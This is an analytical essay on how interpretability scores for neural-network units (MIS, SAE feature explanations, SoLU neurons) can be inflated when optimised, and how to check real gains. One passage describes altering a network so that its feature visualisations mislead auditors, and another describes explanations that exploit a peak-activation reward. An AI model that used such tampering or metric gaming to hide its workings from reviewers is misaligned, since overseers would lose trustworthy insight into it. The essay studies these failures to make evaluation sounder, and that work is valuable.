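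Researchers could separate these cases by scoring the same units with exemplars, feature visualisations and sentences, using items that can't be answered correctly by a rule that ignores the explanation. The studies of language models here all used sentences, so we can't tell from them whether the methods would still agree on such items.

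## What happens when a score is optimised

Most of the units in these studies came from networks that nobody had designed to score well, but an automatic score could change that. Zimmermann and colleagues hope the MIS will let researchers build more interpretable networks by optimising for interpretability directly, because "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Ordinary training doesn't seem to make networks more interpretable. Among their 835 networks, the more accurate image classifiers tended to have lower scores.

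Nobody appears to have published a network trained to raise its MIS, and the score would be awkward to train on. When it is computed with exemplars, it depends on the network only through which images are in a unit's top 200 and bottom 200. Most of the tiny parameter changes made in training leave both lists unchanged, so the score usually stays the same and can't be used to work out which changes would raise it.

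Other measures are closer to being training targets. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) proposes, with training in mind, measuring the distances between vector encodings of the examples that activate a neuron. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) describes earlier work that trained language models to lower, rather than raise, a monosemanticity score, and argues that the score lacked experimental validation.

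A score can rise without anyone understanding the unit better. The explanation may suit the evaluator rather than describe the unit accurately. Someone may have changed the unit's behaviour only on the inputs that the method uses. Or the researchers may have run the test several times and reported only the best result.

### Training the explainer

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to write explanations that do well on an automatic test. Their explainer doesn't read example passages. It receives the feature's direction, inserted among its own activations, and puts it into words. It first learned to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia. The main training then had four steps:

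1. The explainer wrote six explanations of a feature.
2. A second language model, the generator, wrote four short texts from each explanation.
3. The researchers ran the texts through the model under study. Each explanation's reward was the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
4. They paired the explanation that had the highest reward with a worse one, and trained the explainer to make the better one more likely.

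They did this for thousands of features, then repeated the process with the improved explainer.

This reward can favour the wrong explanation. Only the strongest of the four texts counts, so an explanation whose texts give activations of 0, 0, 0 and 12 beats one whose texts give 10 all four times. The reward also doesn't fall when an explanation leaves out some of what activates the feature. Suppose a feature responds to the word "hates" anywhere, and one activating passage in five is a film title. The explanation "film titles containing 'hates'" could earn the highest reward because every text that fits it activates the feature, even though it covers only a fifth of the activating passages.

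One published example may be of this kind. For a feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the trained explainer described film titles that include "Hates", and the generator wrote a sentence listing three such titles. The feature's activation reached 12.4 on that sentence, while the highest value stored on Neuronpedia was 3.0. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that their explainer improved on the data it started from. They may be right, since Neuronpedia's passages are only a sample of text. But a reward for peak activation would also favour explanations that lead a generator to put many trigger words close together, which ordinary writing rarely does.

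He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new features per layer, using three automatic tests:

- Generative accuracy is the closest to the training reward. A language model writes ten sentences from the explanation, and the score is the share that push the feature above half of its stored maximum.
- For the input score, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five on unrelated subjects. The explanation passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average.
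- For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. The explanation passes if a judge model can use it to pick the right text out of the three, so guessing gives 33%.

The results for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Test | Neuronpedia's default explanations | GPT-5's explanations | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 33.9% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
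| Input score | 49.0% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Output score | 69.3% | 70.0% | 76.0% |

Compared with the default explanations, the trained explainer gained 24.5 points on generative accuracy, 19.0 on the input score and 6.7 on the output score. The gains shrink as the test becomes less like the reward, but this is probably not overfitting, since GPT-5 had no training on the reward and its gains shrink in the same way, from 20.5 to 14.3 to 0.7. The output score probably just varies less between explanations. The trained explainer's largest lead over GPT-5 is 6.0 points, on the output score, and it is barely distinguishable from chance. Across six layers in three models, the trained explainer came first on generative accuracy every time and on the other two scores in ten of twelve comparisons.

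There was a clearer sign of overfitting when He and colleagues raised the number of candidate explanations per feature from two to six to ten. Generative accuracy kept rising, but the output score kept falling. They conclude that optimising strictly for activation makes an explanation capture less of the feature's broader meaning, and they settled on six candidates.

They also asked three people to use each explanation to pick which of two texts on similar subjects activated the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other did not activate it at all. On average, people were right on 43.7 of 50 features with the trained explainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 31.0 with the default ones. Guessing would give 25. The lead over Claude could easily be chance, but the lead over the default explanations is large. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to human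 readers.

It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to other automatic evaluators. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing but don't name the generator used in training, so it may have been the same model that ran the tests. They also didn't evaluate the explanations with detection, fuzzing or simulation. Detection would be the most useful addition, because it includes real passages that activate the feature weakly, and an overly narrow explanation would miss many of them.

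### Changing the unit where the method looks

Researchers can also leave the explanation method alone and change the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build language models with more interpretable neurons at Anthropic. They replaced the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

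SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each number by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This weakens a concept spread over many neurons much more than a concept carried by one.

To test the result, some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages per neuron for a minute or two, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

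Competition alone made the models perform as if they were 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales each layer's activations to a standard size. But this step also enlarges the spread-out patterns that competition had shrunk, so the rest of the model can still use them. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that some of the mixing had moved into weak activations, which the test didn't cover.

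Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the test. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least when someone tries to make the strong activations uniform. A score can therefore track interpretability well in ordinary networks but stop doing so when people design networks to raise it.

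The MIS could have the same problem. Its correlation of 0.80 with human scores was measured on networks that nobody had optimised for it. When Zimmermann and colleagues picked out the units with the highest MIS, people found them easiest, but selecting existing units optimises the score much less strongly than training new ones. The human test also uses the same kind of extreme images as the MIS, which make up about 0.03% of the ImageNet training set, so mixing on any other images would leave both scores unchanged.

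*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why the mixing is hard to remove. In its example, a text has four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, or prediction error, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

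Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce language models made up entirely of single-meaning neurons, and turned to SAEs. They also examined features at every level of activation. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 25% when it is barely active. A test that used only the strongest activations would miss this difference. Still, strong activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so interpreting them correctly matters more.

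*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show an unrelated picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while it behaves almost normally on other inputs. In one altered network, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units in a layer had nearly identical visualisations and accuracy did not change. A score based on visualisations could change a great deal in both networks, even though the units' exemplars would stay much the same.

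Geirhos and colleagues accept that such tampering may rarely be realistic, although a company might want to hide something from an auditor. More generally, they found that ordinary networks process visualisations largely along different paths from natural images, so a visualisation can mislead even without tampering.

### Reporting the best result

A score can also rise when neither the explanation nor the unit has changed. The best score from several runs tends to be too high, as does the highest score across several methods. If the errors in five runs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best score is too high by about 0.12 on average.

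Choosing the best of five explanations is more defensible, because some explanations are better than others. Suppose the explanations' true scores and the test's errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner's measured score will be about 0.16 above the average explanation's, and half of that difference will come from test error. A new test of the winning explanation removes that half and leaves the real gain of about 0.08.

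Picking the best units has the same effect. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a unit's expected score on a repeat is

average + ICC × (its score − average)

For detection on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found an ICC of 0.178 across draws of passages, with an average score of about 0.62. A feature that scored 0.80 on one draw would therefore be expected to score about 0.65 on the next. Anyone who publishes a list of the best features should score them again on new passages and report the new scores.

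### Averages that hide the busiest features

The score of a whole SAE is usually the average over its features, so a designer can raise it by adding features that easily score high. Suppose 1,000 features average 0.60, and the designer adds another 1,000 that rarely activate, respond to one word each and score 0.90. The average rises to 0.75, although none of the original features is any clearer.

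In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang give more attention to the features that account for most of the activation. They define the dominance of feature i on an input x as its share of the total:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

Here fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, and the sum runs over all the features. If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6. Averaging this over many inputs gives the feature's mean dominance, which can serve as its weight. Suppose one feature has a mean dominance of 0.7 and scores 0.50, while three others each have a mean dominance of 0.1 and score 0.90. The plain average score is 0.80, but the weighted average is 0.62.

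Real SAEs are less extreme, but a few features account for a large share of the activation. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features contributed a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs.

Zhang and Wang scored each feature by giving a judge model an explanation and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and asking it to rank them. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs, and the gap persisted when they combined two explainers with two judges on a smaller set.

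The overall gap is small. If the dominant quarter supplied 80% of the activation, weighting by dominance would lower the average only from 63.5% to 62.3%. The gap also depends on the type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant, while two other types showed no significant gap. A plain average could therefore mislead someone comparing types of SAE, even though it makes little difference to most individual results.

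High scores can also hide duplication. Zhang and Wang describe one feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". The two rarely activate together, but they push the model's output in much the same direction. Both could score highly for their inputs, and neither score would reveal how similar their effects are.

### Checking a gain with something new

The standard check for overfitting is to test on material not used in training. For an interpretability score, researchers can hold back test data, an evaluator or an explanation method. If a gain in the score disappears on new passages or images, it depended on the old ones. If the gain remains on new data but disappears with a new evaluator, the explanation was probably suited to the old evaluator in particular.

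When a formula or a language model does the scoring, people are the natural evaluators to keep out of the optimisation and use as a separate check. Human evaluation is expensive (the study of 767 image units cost at least $12,000), but a small sample may be enough, as it was when people checked the units with the highest and lowest MIS.

The result is harder to interpret when researchers hold back an explanation method. Suppose they train a network until its exemplar scores rise from 0.70 to 0.90, while its feature visualisation scores stay at 0.60. The training may have exploited a weakness in the exemplar test, or people who use exemplars may understand the units better. In the second case, the gain is part of the unit-by-method term. Researchers could repeat the exemplar test with new people and with images from the whole activation range. If the gain remains, it is real for exemplars,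 even if it doesn't extend to other methods.

A held-back measure can also miss a real improvement. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) added a term to a network's training that groups related neurons. Changing the activations of these groups affected the network's output more than changing random sets of neurons did, but individual neurons were no more selective than before. If the researchers had checked only a held-back score for single neurons, they would have concluded that nothing had improved.

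Two measures that agree now may also stop agreeing once someone optimises one of them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers using more than 15,000 human responses to two tests, one on where in an image a feature is active and the other on what it represents. On both tests, models trained for general use were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images. The paper recommends training objectives that make activations more local. Such training would almost automatically raise scores on the "where" test, so the "what" test would be the better check.

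Using test data from the whole activation range protects against units that are uniform only at their highest activations. Zhang and Wang checked this with 80 artificial features, comparing a correct explanation of each with one that swapped high and medium activation. Their ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80. A test that predicts activation in fixed steps did so for 67, and tests that check only whether a feature is active did so for at most 22. The MonoSemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives only partial protection, because it gives more weight to strongly activating images.

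Combining several methods gives some protection too. Suppose a unit scores 0.60 under each of three methods, and someone raises one of the scores to 0.90 by exploiting that method. The mean rises only to 0.70, though that could still put the unit ahead of one with an uninflated mean of 0.68. The maximum rises to 0.90, while the minimum stays at 0.60. Reporting the three scores separately would make the odd one easy to spot.

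None of these rules helps if the methods share a weakness. If exemplars, feature visualisations and sentences are all tested on a unit's most extreme images, making the unit uniform on those images can raise all three scores. If each score rises by 0.3, so do the mean, the maximum and the minimum. Adding a fourth method tested on the same images could not expose the problem, but adding test images from the middle of the unit's range could.
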